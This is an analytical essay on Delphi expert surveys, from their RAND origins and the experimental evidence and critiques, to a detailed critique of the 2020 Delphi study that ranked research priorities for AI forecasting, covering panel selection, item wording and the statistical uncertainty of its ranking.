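# Delphi studies for setting research priorities in AI forecasting: design, response patterns and analysis problems

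## What a Delphi study is and how it came to be used for research agendas

A Delphi study is a survey of a chosen panel of experts in two or more rounds. The experts answer separately and anonymously, and between rounds the researchers send everyone a summary of the panel's answers. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a Delphi study to decide which questions and methods should come first in AI forecasting, the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do and when. The study produced a ranking of research topics. The reliability of that ranking depends partly on the Delphi method, which its inventors designed for a rather different purpose.

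### The classical procedure

*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) explains the standard version with a worked example, a question about the size of the world's population in 2000. Bernice Brown worked at the RAND Corporation, the Californian research institute where Delphi began.

The first step is to choose the panel. For this question Brown wanted sociologists, demographers and specialists in population growth, but she thought the choice was difficult even when everyone agrees on the kind of expertise required. Panelists can be chosen by their standing among colleagues, years of experience, access to information or self-rated competence, and these criteria can select different people.

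In the first round, each panellist writes down an estimate and rates their competence on the question, relative to the other questions in the set, from 1 (strongest) to 4. The facilitators (the researchers who run the study) then calculate the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. In the second round, panellists see both figures, may revise their estimates and must give reasons. In the population example, panellists with low estimates cited the spread of birth control and rising prosperity, while those with high estimates expected medical advances and better agriculture.

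The third questionnaire contains the new median and range, together with a summary of the reasons on each side. Panellists now criticise those reasons and say which ones fail to convince them. In the fourth round they read the counter-arguments and give a last estimate, and the median of these last estimates stands as the panel's answer. There are variants. In the one that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described, the facilitators ask only the panellists outside the interquartile range to defend or rethink their answers. (This is Olaf Helmer, who usually published under the shorter name.)

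Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reduced the method to three features: anonymous opinions, controlled feedback, and a group answer expressed as a statistic. Each addresses a problem that arises when experts meet in person.

Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of status and the fear of losing face. Brown objected that in committees one dominant, persuasive person can sway the group, members want the group's approval, and people dislike retreating from an opinion they have stated in public. An anonymous panellist can change an estimate from 4 billion to 6 billion without embarrassment, and can disagree with a famous colleague without knowing whose view it is.

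Controlled feedback replaces the debate. Panellists still learn of arguments they had overlooked, but they read them in a facilitator's summary, without the oratory. Some pressure to conform remains. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, conceded that a panellist who sees the range of the group's opinions feels a "milder form of anonymous social pressure". Helmer's variant adds a practical pressure, since only panellists far from the median have to defend their answers in writing.

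Because the group's answer is reported as a median, the panellists do not have to agree, and one extreme answer hardly changes the result. The drawback is that the panellist who gave the extreme answer may be right. Gordon and Helmer accepted part of this objection. They agreed that a panel should reject an outlying view only after hearing the reasons for it, and admitted that they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for their reasons.

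### Origins at RAND

The Delphi method dates from the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND ran experiments on how well groups of experts predict (Dayé, 2018, *How to train your oracle*). The best known of these experiments was not openly published until about ten years later, in Dalkey and Helmer's (1963) *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, which gave the aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Seven experts were asked to choose the best set of industrial targets for an atomic attack and to estimate how many bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and third.

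According to Brown, the largest estimate of the number of bombs was about 100 times the smallest in the first round, but only about three times the smallest by the last. The experts still chose quite different targets, and the steel industry was the only one they all included. A narrow spread of scores can hide this kind of disagreement in any Delphi study.

Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study was the first to apply the method to long-range forecasting. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five were RAND staff and seven were RAND consultants; the others included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and ran in four rounds about two months apart.

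The science panel shows how much the facilitators decided. In an open-ended first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked panellists to suggest inventions and breakthroughs, then condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, panellists spread probabilities for each item over a series of time periods. The facilitators used these to calculate the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance. They judged that the panel had reached reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items, and chose 17 of the remaining 39 at their own discretion for another round. On questions that the panels answered more than once, the interquartile range typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width.

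An early questionnaire for the automation panel included an item about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper end of the interquartile range was "never". Gordon and Helmer then changed the item to a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median was 1995, with a range from 1985 to 2025. For the last round, they added that comprehension meant only an ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The final median was 1990, with a range from 1984 to 2000.

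Both the item and the panel had changed, so this should not be read as experts gradually persuading one another. The new item was easier, since a machine could do very well on IQ tests and still be a long way from the most significant intelligence on earth. Ten people returned the automation questionnaire in the second round and nineteen in the fourth, and only 15 per cent of all those who took part in that panel answered all four rounds.

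Gordon and Helmer listed unstable membership first among the faults of their procedure. They also suspected that panellists had answered questions outside their competence, and leaned towards encouraging them to leave an item blank when they felt unsure of their judgement. A possible refinement was to have panellists answer every question and rate their own competence on each. An analyst cannot tell whether a blank came from an expert who felt unqualified or one who ran out of time, whereas a low competence rating is at least unambiguous.

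### Dates, disagreements and priorities

The classical use of Delphi is to forecast a date or a quantity. In 1970 Murray Turoff described another use, the policy Delphi, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues characterise as a way to generate opposing views of a topic. The facilitator wants a good case for each side of a policy question. Panellists use the summaries to answer each other's arguments, and the study can succeed even if they still disagree at the end.

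Researchers also use Delphi to rank things, including research topics. Gordon and Helmer did something similar in 1964. They first asked the science panel for breakthroughs that panellists regarded as "both urgently needed and feasible" within fifty years, which combines a value judgement with a forecast. The weapons panel suggested 58 systems and rated them for effectiveness and feasibility, on scales from 0 to 10 in the published results, and the facilitators dropped any that a majority rated low on either. The automation panel proposed ten measures against unemployment and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and the probability that it would be carried out.

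The averages on those last three scales were highly correlated. Perhaps the effective measures really were the desirable and likely ones, or perhaps panellists who liked a measure rated it higher on every scale. The averages don't show which explanation is right, and the same problem arises in any study where one person rates an item on two scales in one sitting.

Brown summarises a 1966 study of American education in which Adelson, Alkin, Carey and Helmer used a stricter method of ranking. Their panel judged nearly a hundred proposed innovations, and in the final round each panellist had to divide an imaginary five-year budget of ten billion dollars among them. Panellists knew the field and were used to making decisions, but they still found this hard. Understandably so, since they could have called every proposal important on a rating scale, but with a fixed budget, giving more to one proposal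 left less for the rest.

Delphi studies have also been used to set research agendas, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite examples from several fields outside AI, including art therapy, acute kidney injury and school counselling. Usually, the panel supplies topics in an open first round, the facilitators merge and tidy them into a list, and the panel scores or ranks the listed topics in later rounds. In 2006, Gordon and Barry (a different Gordon) had a panel rank research topics in school nursing over two rounds, after the topics had been identified. Dimmitt and colleagues' 2005 study of school counselling also included an opening round in which panellists identified the goals of research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues modelled their own study on these two and ended it with scores for importance and feasibility.

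The open first round matters in a research agenda because a topic that no panellist thinks of, or that a facilitator merges into a broader one, never gets its own score. Gordon and Helmer described a similar limit in forecasting when they said that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

### Why a priority is harder to check than a forecast

The population panel's median forecast for the year 2000 was about 5.1 billion people, roughly a billion below the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. The date for the machine with an IQ above 150 was too early, since none existed by 1990 or even by 2000. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) reviewed the 1964 forecasts for RAND and could sort many of them into hits, such as artificial organs, and misses, such as control of gravity.

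There is no comparable exercise for a list of priorities. When RAND staff tested Delphi on almanac questions in 1964, Brown reports, they measured the accuracy of a group by adding up, over all the questions, the absolute value of

log(*x*/*T*),

where *x* is the group's median and *T* is the true answer. A group that is exactly right scores zero on a question, and one that is out by a factor of two scores the same whether it is too high or too low. Now suppose that a panel gives some research topic an average importance of 4.2 out of 5. That can serve as *x*. But nobody has a *T* to divide it by, and no date is coming on which somebody will.

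Accuracy is not the only measure of a good forecast. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, proposes judging forecasts by how well they help planners tell genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. By that standard, an inaccurate forecast can be useful, and a list of priorities might be too. Still, a forecast's users will eventually be able to compare it with what happened and learn from the comparison.

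Part of a priority can also be checked against outcomes. A feasibility score is close to a prediction, so if panellists call a project feasible and several competent teams then fail at it, that counts against the score. Importance is harder to check. Researchers may later take up the top-ranked topics, but they may do so because of the ranking. Judging whether the ranking directed effort well would require knowing not only whether that work proved valuable, but also what the neglected topics would have yielded, and nobody did that work. A second panel could score the same list, but matching rankings would only be evidence that experts share a view, which could still be mistaken.

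One of the 1964 panellists raised a related worry, that publishing a forecast might make it come true or prevent it. Gordon and Helmer replied that a forecaster could still give a consistent probability. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event once someone has announced that its probability is *x*. The forecast is consistent if *f*(*x*) = *x*, and some value of *x* always satisfies this if *f* is continuous. But they granted that a panellist might shade an answer to influence events, and so become in part "a would-be manipulator of the future".

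A Delphi study that sets a research agenda is meant to influence events. The people best qualified to sit on the panel often work on the topics they are scoring, and a high score may bring their own work attention or money. They may score their own topics highly without being cynical, since most people choose a research topic because they think it important. A lopsided panel can cause errors in a forecast, which the outcome may later expose. In a ranking of priorities, the panel's membership directly affects the result, and so does the choice of which panellists' scores to count when some of them leave items blank.

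## What experiments and critics had shown about Delphi panels

To test whether Delphi improves a panel's judgement, researchers need questions whose answers they can check. RAND ran a long series of such tests in 1968. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reported on 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, who were paid to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to estimate them, which is roughly the position of an expert making a forecast.

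### Dalkey's almanac questions

The first guesses were far apart, often by a factor of 10,000 on a single question. Each student then saw the group's median and interquartile range and answered again. Across 220 questions, the median became more accurate on 89, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51, so 64 per cent of the changes in accuracy were improvements. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, and each of the eleven groups behind these figures had at least as many improvements as losses. But the medians didn't move far, and Dalkey described the improvement as not particularly impressive.

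Dalkey checked whether the students would have improved just by thinking again, using two groups that answered twice without seeing anyone else's answers. In one, the median got better on 9 of the 20 questions and worse on 9. In the other, it got better on 4 and worse on 7. In a parallel group that did see the median, it got better on 8 and worse on 5. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the gain came from the feedback.

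If feedback only makes people far from the median move towards it, the answers bunch together but the median stays the same, because nobody has crossed it. Dalkey explained the improvement through the "holdouts", the students who did not change their answers. As a group, they were closer to the truth in the first round than the students who did. When the others moved towards the group's average (here the geometric mean, which shifts more readily than the median), that average shifted towards the holdouts, and so usually towards the truth. This explains only part of the improvement. Among students equally far from the median, those whose first answers were further from the truth also moved further, but distance from the median had a much stronger effect than distance from the truth.

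Dalkey also tested whether disagreement is a sign that a panel is wrong. He compared the error on each question, on a logarithmic scale, with the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely they spread around their average. The correlation was 0.26, too weak to be much use on any one question. Averaged over many questions, however, error rose very regularly with spread, and questions with twice the spread had about twice the error.

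For a given spread, the average error was larger in the second round than in the first, because feedback had made the students' answers converge faster than they improved. A narrow range at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same range at the start.

The students who rated their own competence highest were not a more accurate subgroup, but the whole group's average rating on a question tracked the accuracy of its answer. Among questions with a fairly narrow spread of answers, the median was typically off by a factor of about 1.9 when the average rating was between 2.5 and 3 on a five-point scale, and by about 1.4 when it was 3 or more. A facilitator can therefore use such ratings to learn which questions the panel is equipped to judge.

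### Delphi against other ways of pooling opinion

A panel can improve between rounds and still do no better than a committee would have done. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments that had compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate judgements in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Against ordinary discussion groups it won five studies and lost one, again with two ties. It had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. (One such method is the nominal group technique, in which panellists discuss their estimates together and then revise them in private.)

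The count of 12 studies to two is weaker evidence for Delphi than it seems. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reported that only five of the 12 found significant gains in accuracy over rounds. Two of those five may have analysed the same data, and one was Rowe and Wright's own. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that was not significant. In the remaining two, it did better only under some conditions. Jolson and Rossow (1971), for example, ran panels of computing staff and naval personnel, and found that accuracy rose over rounds on questions in the panel's own field and fell on questions outside it. In one of the two studies that went against Delphi, a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, the panels' final answers were worse than their first ones on seven of eight items.

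Some comparisons also contradict Dalkey on feedback. In experiments by Boje and Murnighan (1982) and by Parenté and colleagues (1984), groups that answered again without feedback did as well as the Delphi groups or better.

Most experimenters used students and a simplified procedure, typically showing them an average without any arguments. Rowe and Wright granted that, on a harsh reading, the studies had tested different techniques and so revealed little about Delphi itself. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their 1999 review, similarly reports that there were few validation studies and that their descriptions often left out relevant conditions. The evidence still favours Delphi for numerical estimates, particularly over an unstructured meeting, but it is hard to tell how strongly it does so for a panel of real experts.

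### Sackman's critique and the replies

About 25 years before that review, RAND, which had invented Delphi, published an attack on the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman drew on about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He concluded that institutions should drop conventional Delphi until experiments had established its validity.

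He began with the experts, and could not find a single study that described the training and experience that qualified each panellist. Directors were tempted to choose people they knew, and those people might have a stake in the field they were judging. One of his examples was a Delphi on safe exposure to asbestos. According to an article in *The New Yorker*, all but one member of its health panel had received consulting fees or research funding from the asbestos industry.

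Sackman also doubted that expertise made much difference, but he claimed more than his evidence supported. In 1972 Bedford had given 25 housewives and 26 experts a long questionnaire about the future of home communications, and found few differences between their answers. Both groups could have been equally wrong, or equally right for different reasons. In Campbell's 1966 study of economic forecasting, the more experienced group was more accurate 20 times and the less experienced group 10 times. Sackman treated this difference as marginal because it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a two-to-one result in a small sample is a poor basis for concluding that experience hardly matters.

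Sackman's objection about sampling holds up better. Panellists are volunteers, not a random sample from a defined population, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. In Bedford's study, the dropouts were more critical of the questionnaire. Few Delphi reports included standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary from one random sample to another. Sackman thought that if researchers had calculated them, many forecasts presented as different would have turned out not to differ significantly.

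Sackman was harshest about consensus. In an experiment that Sherif published in 1936, people in a completely dark room watched a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People judging alone gave quite different estimates of how far it moved, but groups of two or three who heard each other's estimates soon settled on a common figure. Sackman argued that Delphi feedback has the same effect, because panellists treat the median as the "correct" answer and move towards it. He called the later agreement "specious" because only the first round contains independent judgements.

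He also suspected that panellists gave little thought to each item. As a panellist in a Bell Canada study, he timed himself and completed 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each.

Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. In 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses. Sackman had anticipated several defences. Some defenders said Delphi was exempt from the standards for psychological tests because it is not one, but he answered that sampling and reliability matter in any research on human subjects. Others called Delphi a tool that needs no fresh validation at each use. He replied that this is true of a ruler, but that a questionnaire is valid only under conditions like those in which it was tested. Defenders also cited Dalkey's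 results, and Sackman objected that estimating a settled fact has little in common with predicting a complex event.

Dalkey's results are evidence against the comparison with the dark room, however. If feedback produced only conformity, the medians should have moved away from the truth about as often as towards it, but they moved towards it more often. The students did converge too much, as Sackman would have expected. Scoring the importance of a research topic may also be closer to the dark room than answering an almanac question is, because the panel has no fact like the number of telephones in Africa to correct its scores.

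### Why panellists change their answers

Rowe and Wright describe their 1996 experiment, which helps to separate persuasion from conformity. Some panellists made their forecasts again without feedback. Others first saw the group's means and medians, and a third set saw other people's reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The other two sets made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. Overall, accuracy rose most among those who saw reasons.

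Dalkey had tried feeding back reasons as well, and found no benefit. But his students saw the reasons alongside the median and quartiles, so they could still move their answers toward the median. They probably also could not give each other very good arguments about topics such as women marines.

Gordon and Helmer had conceded that panellists still feel some pressure to conform when they are anonymous. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reached the same conclusion from research in social psychology. They suggested, for instance, that panellists may treat another person's confidence as a mark of status, even though it is not a reliable guide to what that person knows.

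Panellists give more flattering reasons for changing their scores. Researchers sorted 2,298 such reasons from three Delphi surveys in which people scored outcomes over two rounds. The most common was having had time to reflect (482 responses). The second was "vicarious thinking", or considering the question from someone else's position (424), and 291 of those responses referred to seeing other participants' scores. In all three surveys, more outcomes met the rule for consensus after the second round than after the first. Scoring outcomes is closer to setting a research agenda than answering almanac questions is. But people who follow the majority may not notice that they are doing it, and may prefer to call it reflection.

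### Would another panel produce the same ranking?

Dalkey examined repeatability separately from accuracy. He drew pairs of groups at random from his pool of students and correlated their medians over twenty questions. The correlation rose with group size and showed no sign of levelling off between three members and eleven. Average error also fell as groups grew, and was still falling at 29 members.

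Rowe and Wright nevertheless recommend panels of five to 20 people, partly because larger ones cost more to run. In the few direct experiments, accuracy did not clearly differ between panels of five, seven, nine and 11, or between panels of three, seven and 11. That advice is about forecasts. A ranking is less stable because its order depends on differences between averages, many of which may be tiny.

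Researchers have seldom put the same questions to two separate panels. Sackman discussed a 1969 study in which McLoughlin had two groups of experts forecast the dates of the same 55 events. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of about three and a half years. One advocate of Delphi called this highly consistent. Sackman pointed out that it left a margin of about seven years either way for events less than about twenty years away.

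Resampling a single panel takes less work than running several. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, started with 23 experts on patient safety, who had scored 54 items from 1 to 4 for importance. They then used the bootstrap, which draws scores at random from the original set, putting each back after drawing it, until the new set is the same size. One expert's score may appear three times and another's not at all. They repeated this 1,000 and then 2,000 times. The averages barely changed, and they concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives stable results.

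But the averages could hardly have changed. Resampled averages centre on the original average whatever the panel is like, so this cannot show that 23 other experts would have agreed. The standard deviations fell sharply, which is also built into the method. The standard error of an average is

*s*/√*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of raters. For item 45, the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.703, and 0.703/√23 is about 0.147. The resampled averages had a standard deviation of 0.146.

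In the same results, item 45 had an average of 3.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.00 to 3.61. Of the other 53 items, 42 had averages inside that interval or on its edge. Because the same experts scored every item, a direct comparison of two items could be more precise than these intervals suggest. Even so, the order of the middle items could easily have come out differently, although the panel clearly separated its highest-scoring items from its lowest.

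The CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, has experts score a long list of research ideas. According to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, journal reviewers often objected that a different group of experts would have produced a substantially different ranking. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) drew samples of between 15 and 90 from the 91 experts who had scored an earlier exercise, to see how the collective opinion settled as the group grew. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, a later exercise with 42 scorers, cites simulations and past experience for a threshold of 40 or more. Sampling from one pool shows only how well a smaller group reproduces that pool's ranking, and a pool that the organisers had recruited differently might settle on another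 order.

The 2020 study of AI forecasting had scores from twelve panellists, well below that threshold. With twelve raters on a 1-to-5 scale, one person changing a score from 1 to 5 moves the average by a third of a point. If the scores for a topic have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error is about 0.29, and the 95 per cent interval extends about 0.64 on either side of the average. With 40 raters it would extend 0.32, and if only eight of the twelve score the topic, it extends 0.84. Twelve raters can therefore distinguish a topic that nearly all of them think vital from one that nearly all think minor, but they can't reliably order topics whose averages are a few tenths apart. These intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they treat the panel as a random sample.

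Adding raters reduces only one kind of error. Suppose that there is a correct score for a topic, that the raters judge independently, and that they share a tendency to be wrong by an amount *b*. The expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

As the panel grows, the second term shrinks and the ranking becomes more repeatable, but the first term stays the same. Choosing panellists with similar training, as Akins and colleagues did, may make the scores steadier but also make a shared error more likely.

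Dalkey could detect shared error on almanac questions because the medians were further from the truth than random sampling would explain. His experiments did not cover value judgements, and he had no such check for them, so he proposed three indirect tests: the answers should not be scattered arbitrarily, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar judgements. A panel whose members all overrate the same kind of research could pass all three tests.

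## The 2020 panel and its first round

By 2020, researchers who wanted to forecast AI progress could consult many surveys but little other work. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, listed eleven earlier studies. Five were surveys about human-level AI, and one extrapolated the growth in computing power used to train leading AI systems. The other five mostly assessed past predictions or proposed ways to make better ones.

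The surveys defined the event to be forecast vaguely. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", and the median answer was 45 years. They also asked when AI would outperform humans at all jobs, and the median was 120 years. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee point out in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) that the two questions were logically equivalent as worded. If a change of description can move the answer by 75 years, choosing and defining the event to forecast is itself a research problem.

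Extending a trend can work very well. In 1995 Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. But chess has an accepted rating system with a long record, and researchers had not agreed on a similar measure for AI as a whole. No one had published an agreed list of questions for the field either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that researchers shared some significant work only on platforms such as Google Docs, which must have made it hard for a newcomer to learn which questions the field considered unsolved.

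Gruetzemacher also used the Delphi study in his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), which has the same main title as the survey paper. There he tested whether a Delphi panel could supply good questions for prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and for forecasting tournaments, where they compete to be accurate.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no dates for the rounds, but the first probably took place in the winter of 2019–20. They looked up citation counts for participating and non-participating experts on 15 February 2020, so they presumably knew by then who had answered. They also thank the AI Safety Research Program, a scheme for students and junior researchers. According to the program's *AISRP 2019* (2020), it ran from October 2019 to March 2020 and included ten weeks in which teams worked remotely on their projects. Panellists therefore most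 likely wrote their open answers before OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. The scoring round must have ended before 20 July 2020, because Gruetzemacher's dissertation of that date describes the agenda as already created.

### Who took part

The facilitators looked for people with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. They also invited two experts who used workshops or scenario planning to think about the future of AI. The field was so small that they identified only 32 people in all, of whom 15 took part.

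| Sector | Invited | Took part | Did not take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Industry | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Nonprofits | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Government | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 15 | 17 |

The response rate was between 40 and 50 per cent in each of the three larger sectors, so nonresponse did not skew the panel much towards one kind of employer. Nonresponse had a larger effect on the share of panellists who had published on the topic. All 17 experts who did not take part had published on it, but five of the 15 panellists had not. Those five had helped to develop forecasting platforms, such as prediction markets, and were involved in forecasting AI progress.

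In other words, all five unpublished invitees took part, compared with ten of the 27 published ones, or 37 per cent. Suppose that publishing had nothing to do with the decision. The probability that a panel of 15, drawn at random from the 32, would include all five is

(15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) / (32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 0.015.

That is about one chance in 67. This slightly overstates the case, since anyone who searches a small data set for its most striking difference will usually find something, but luck is still not a very good explanation here.

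The two groups were closer in academic standing. The ten published panellists had a median of 1,195 citations and a median h-index of 11, compared with 2,088 and 12 for the 17 nonrespondents. (An h-index of 12 means that a researcher has 12 papers with at least 12 citations each.) The mean citation counts were far higher, at about 5,978 for the panellists and 7,455 for the nonrespondents, because both groups included a few very heavily cited people. The medians are the better guide because one such person can greatly change the mean of a group this small. However, the medians exclude the five panellists who had not published on the topic, so they cover only two-thirds of the panel.

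Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that the panel was "generally representative" of the people they had invited. After considering the nonrespondents' published work, they saw no sign that another sample would have changed the broad results. But they also listed as limitations that self-selection probably affected the results and that practitioners seemed to be overrepresented compared with researchers. Both statements can be true only if practitioners and researchers have roughly the same priorities for the field. The five platform builders made up 16 per cent of the invitees and 33 per cent of the panel, so any difference in their priorities would have counted for about twice as much as it should.

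There was already some reason to expect groups of experts to differ. For their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee had recruited people at three AI conferences, and the conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. People at the conference on human-level AI expected faster progress and were less uncertain about it. Views about research priorities might vary less than forecasts, but the result shows that where researchers recruit experts can change the answers they get.

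There is little sign that the platform builders used the study to promote their own tools, since prediction markets and forecasting tournaments both received below-average importance scores among the methods. This is weak evidence, because eight panellists scored each of the two and the published results do not show which eight. Six of the 17 nonrespondents were not known to be working on AI forecasting at the time, so the panel may have lost little by their absence. The facilitators could only guess at the views of the other eleven from papers those researchers had written for other purposes.

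Even a representative sample of the 32 would have reflected any bias in the list. Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced the agenda on 10 August 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They described the panellists as 15 leading researchers and told readers that most of them belonged to the same community. People who read and argue with one another online are likely to share some assumptions about which questions matter. A higher response rate would not have removed those shared assumptions and might have made them harder to notice.

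Sackman had complained that Delphi reports hardly ever described what qualified the panellists. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, however, published the sectors, citation figures and publication records of both groups, without naming anyone. Without these details, readers could not question their conclusion.

### From open answers to a list

The first-round questionnaire had four open questions, with no limit on the length of the answers. The facilitators asked panellists:

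1. whether forecasting AI progress was, or could become, a well-defined research topic, and why;
2. which questions researchers in the field should prioritise;
3. which methods they should use to answer those questions;
4. whether any important topics were neglected, and why.

The last question sensibly gave panellists a second chance to mention topics that the obvious answers to the other questions would leave out. But the facilitators rewrote the neglected topics as questions and added them to the main list without marking them, so panellists could not tell which topics their colleagues had singled out as neglected, and readers of the published agenda can't either.

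Four facilitators condensed the answers. They merged duplicates, paraphrased most of the remaining questions in as few words as possible, and grouped similar ones into clusters, each under a more general question. They ordered the clusters by the number of related answers, then rearranged them slightly to show how the clusters were connected. Eight questions fitted no cluster. They put one of these, on how to evaluate overall AI progress, third on the list and the other seven at the end. The result was a list of 39 questions, along with 29 methods.

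Counting answers is a reasonable way to begin, but the count depends on how broadly the facilitators defined each cluster. Splitting a broad cluster in two could move both halves down the list. The last seven questions were at the end because they didn't fit anywhere else, so their position does not measure their importance. Panellists later put two of them among the ten most important questions.

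Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they left out none of the questions panellists suggested, but acknowledge that the short versions lost nuances. This made some items ambiguous. One question was how effective long-term forecasting of AI progress could be, but the facilitators didn't define "effective" or "long-term" until after the panellists had given their scores. In the published agenda, they interpreted effectiveness as a combination of accuracy and precision, and defined long-term forecasts as those looking more than five years ahead. A panellist thinking of forecasts for 2027 and one thinking of forecasts for 2070 would have had good reason to score feasibility differently, and the scores don't show whether panellists actually disagreed or just had different time spans in mind.

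The facilitators replaced a panellist's longer description with the phrase "item response theory", the name of a family of statistical models that can describe an AI system's abilities. They later conceded that the phrase may have been a poor substitute. Only two people scored it, perhaps because most of the others did not recognise the name.

The lists also described similar ideas in very different terms. One question was how to develop a broader discipline for measuring AI progress, "like psychometrics" (the measurement of human mental abilities), and one method was "aggregating into metrics for human comparison". Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that both dealt with much the same issue, but panellists gave the question one of the lowest importance scores among the questions and the method one of the highest among the methods. They suggested that semantics could have caused the difference,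 which would mean that the scores partly reflected the facilitators' choice of words.

Other items combined two questions. For example, panellists had to give a single importance score to the nature of information hazards (the harm that publishing a forecast might do) and to the way forecasters should decide what to release. A panellist who thought the nature of the hazards was obvious but the decisions were hard could not express this. The parent question of the first cluster, on the most important forecasting targets, received no score because the facilitators accidentally left it off the scoring sheet.

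### What panellists saw before they scored

The facilitators put the list into a shared Google document, below a summary of the first round. The summary reported general agreement that AI forecasting was, or could become, a well-defined field. It also reported that the most common questions were about the inputs to AI progress and how to measure its outputs.

On methods, the summary reported that about 60 per cent favoured statistical modelling, which uses indicators or metrics of AI progress, about 25 per cent favoured judgmental techniques, which rely on people's estimates, and about 15 per cent favoured hybrids of the two. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not explain what they counted. The figures could be rounded shares of the 15 panellists, since nine, four and two panellists would make 60, 27 and 13 per cent, but they could also be shares of the answers. If nine panellists did favour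 statistical modelling, the share among all 32 invitees could have been from 28 per cent, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, to 81 per cent, if all of them did.

Panellists therefore knew something about the group's opinion before they scored anything. They had seen the percentages, and both the document and the scoring sheet kept the facilitators' order, with the most frequently mentioned clusters near the top. The order could have influenced panellists even if they did not know how it was chosen, since people tend to take more care over the beginning of a long list than the end. It clearly did not determine the results, since the highest-scoring question came from the eighth cluster and the highest-scoring method was the hybrid approach. But it may have had a smaller effect, which nobody can measure because everyone saw the same order. Shuffling the items for each panellist would have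 been a simple way to deal with this.

In their 2020 abstract, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that no published document gave an "objective overview" of AI forecasting. In the 2021 journal version, they changed "objective" to "balanced", which is a more realistic standard for an agenda that depends on so many editorial decisions.

The shared document was also meant for discussion. Panellists could comment and suggest changes anonymously, and the facilitators asked them to discuss any disagreements in the comments. The facilitators described this step as new. They made it optional so that panellists wouldn't drop out before the scoring, and received two minor comments.

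Two comments from 15 people are very little evidence that the facilitators paraphrased the answers accurately. Some of the silence may have meant approval of the list, but experts who had already answered four open questions had little reason to proofread a summary of everyone else's answers, especially when the facilitators had said that this was optional. The later trouble with item response theory also suggests that panellists let unclear items pass.

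The panellists also had little debate. Unlike Brown's panel, they had no round for criticising one another's reasons. The facilitators asked for reasons only in the first and last of the four questions, and did not ask why a panellist would prioritise a given question or method. Some panellists may have explained anyway, but the list gave the topics without arguments for or against them. The panellists therefore saw almost none of one another's reasons, the kind of feedback that had helped most in Rowe and Wright's experiment.

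### A single round of scores

After the discussion period, panellists scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The study ended there, whereas in a classical Delphi study they would have seen the group's averages and had a chance to revise their scores. The 2020 study still had two rounds, anonymity among the panellists and a statistical group answer, but its feedback was about which topics people had suggested and how often. It was also shorter than Gordon and Barry's school-nursing study, one of the studies it was modelled on, which had two ranking rounds.

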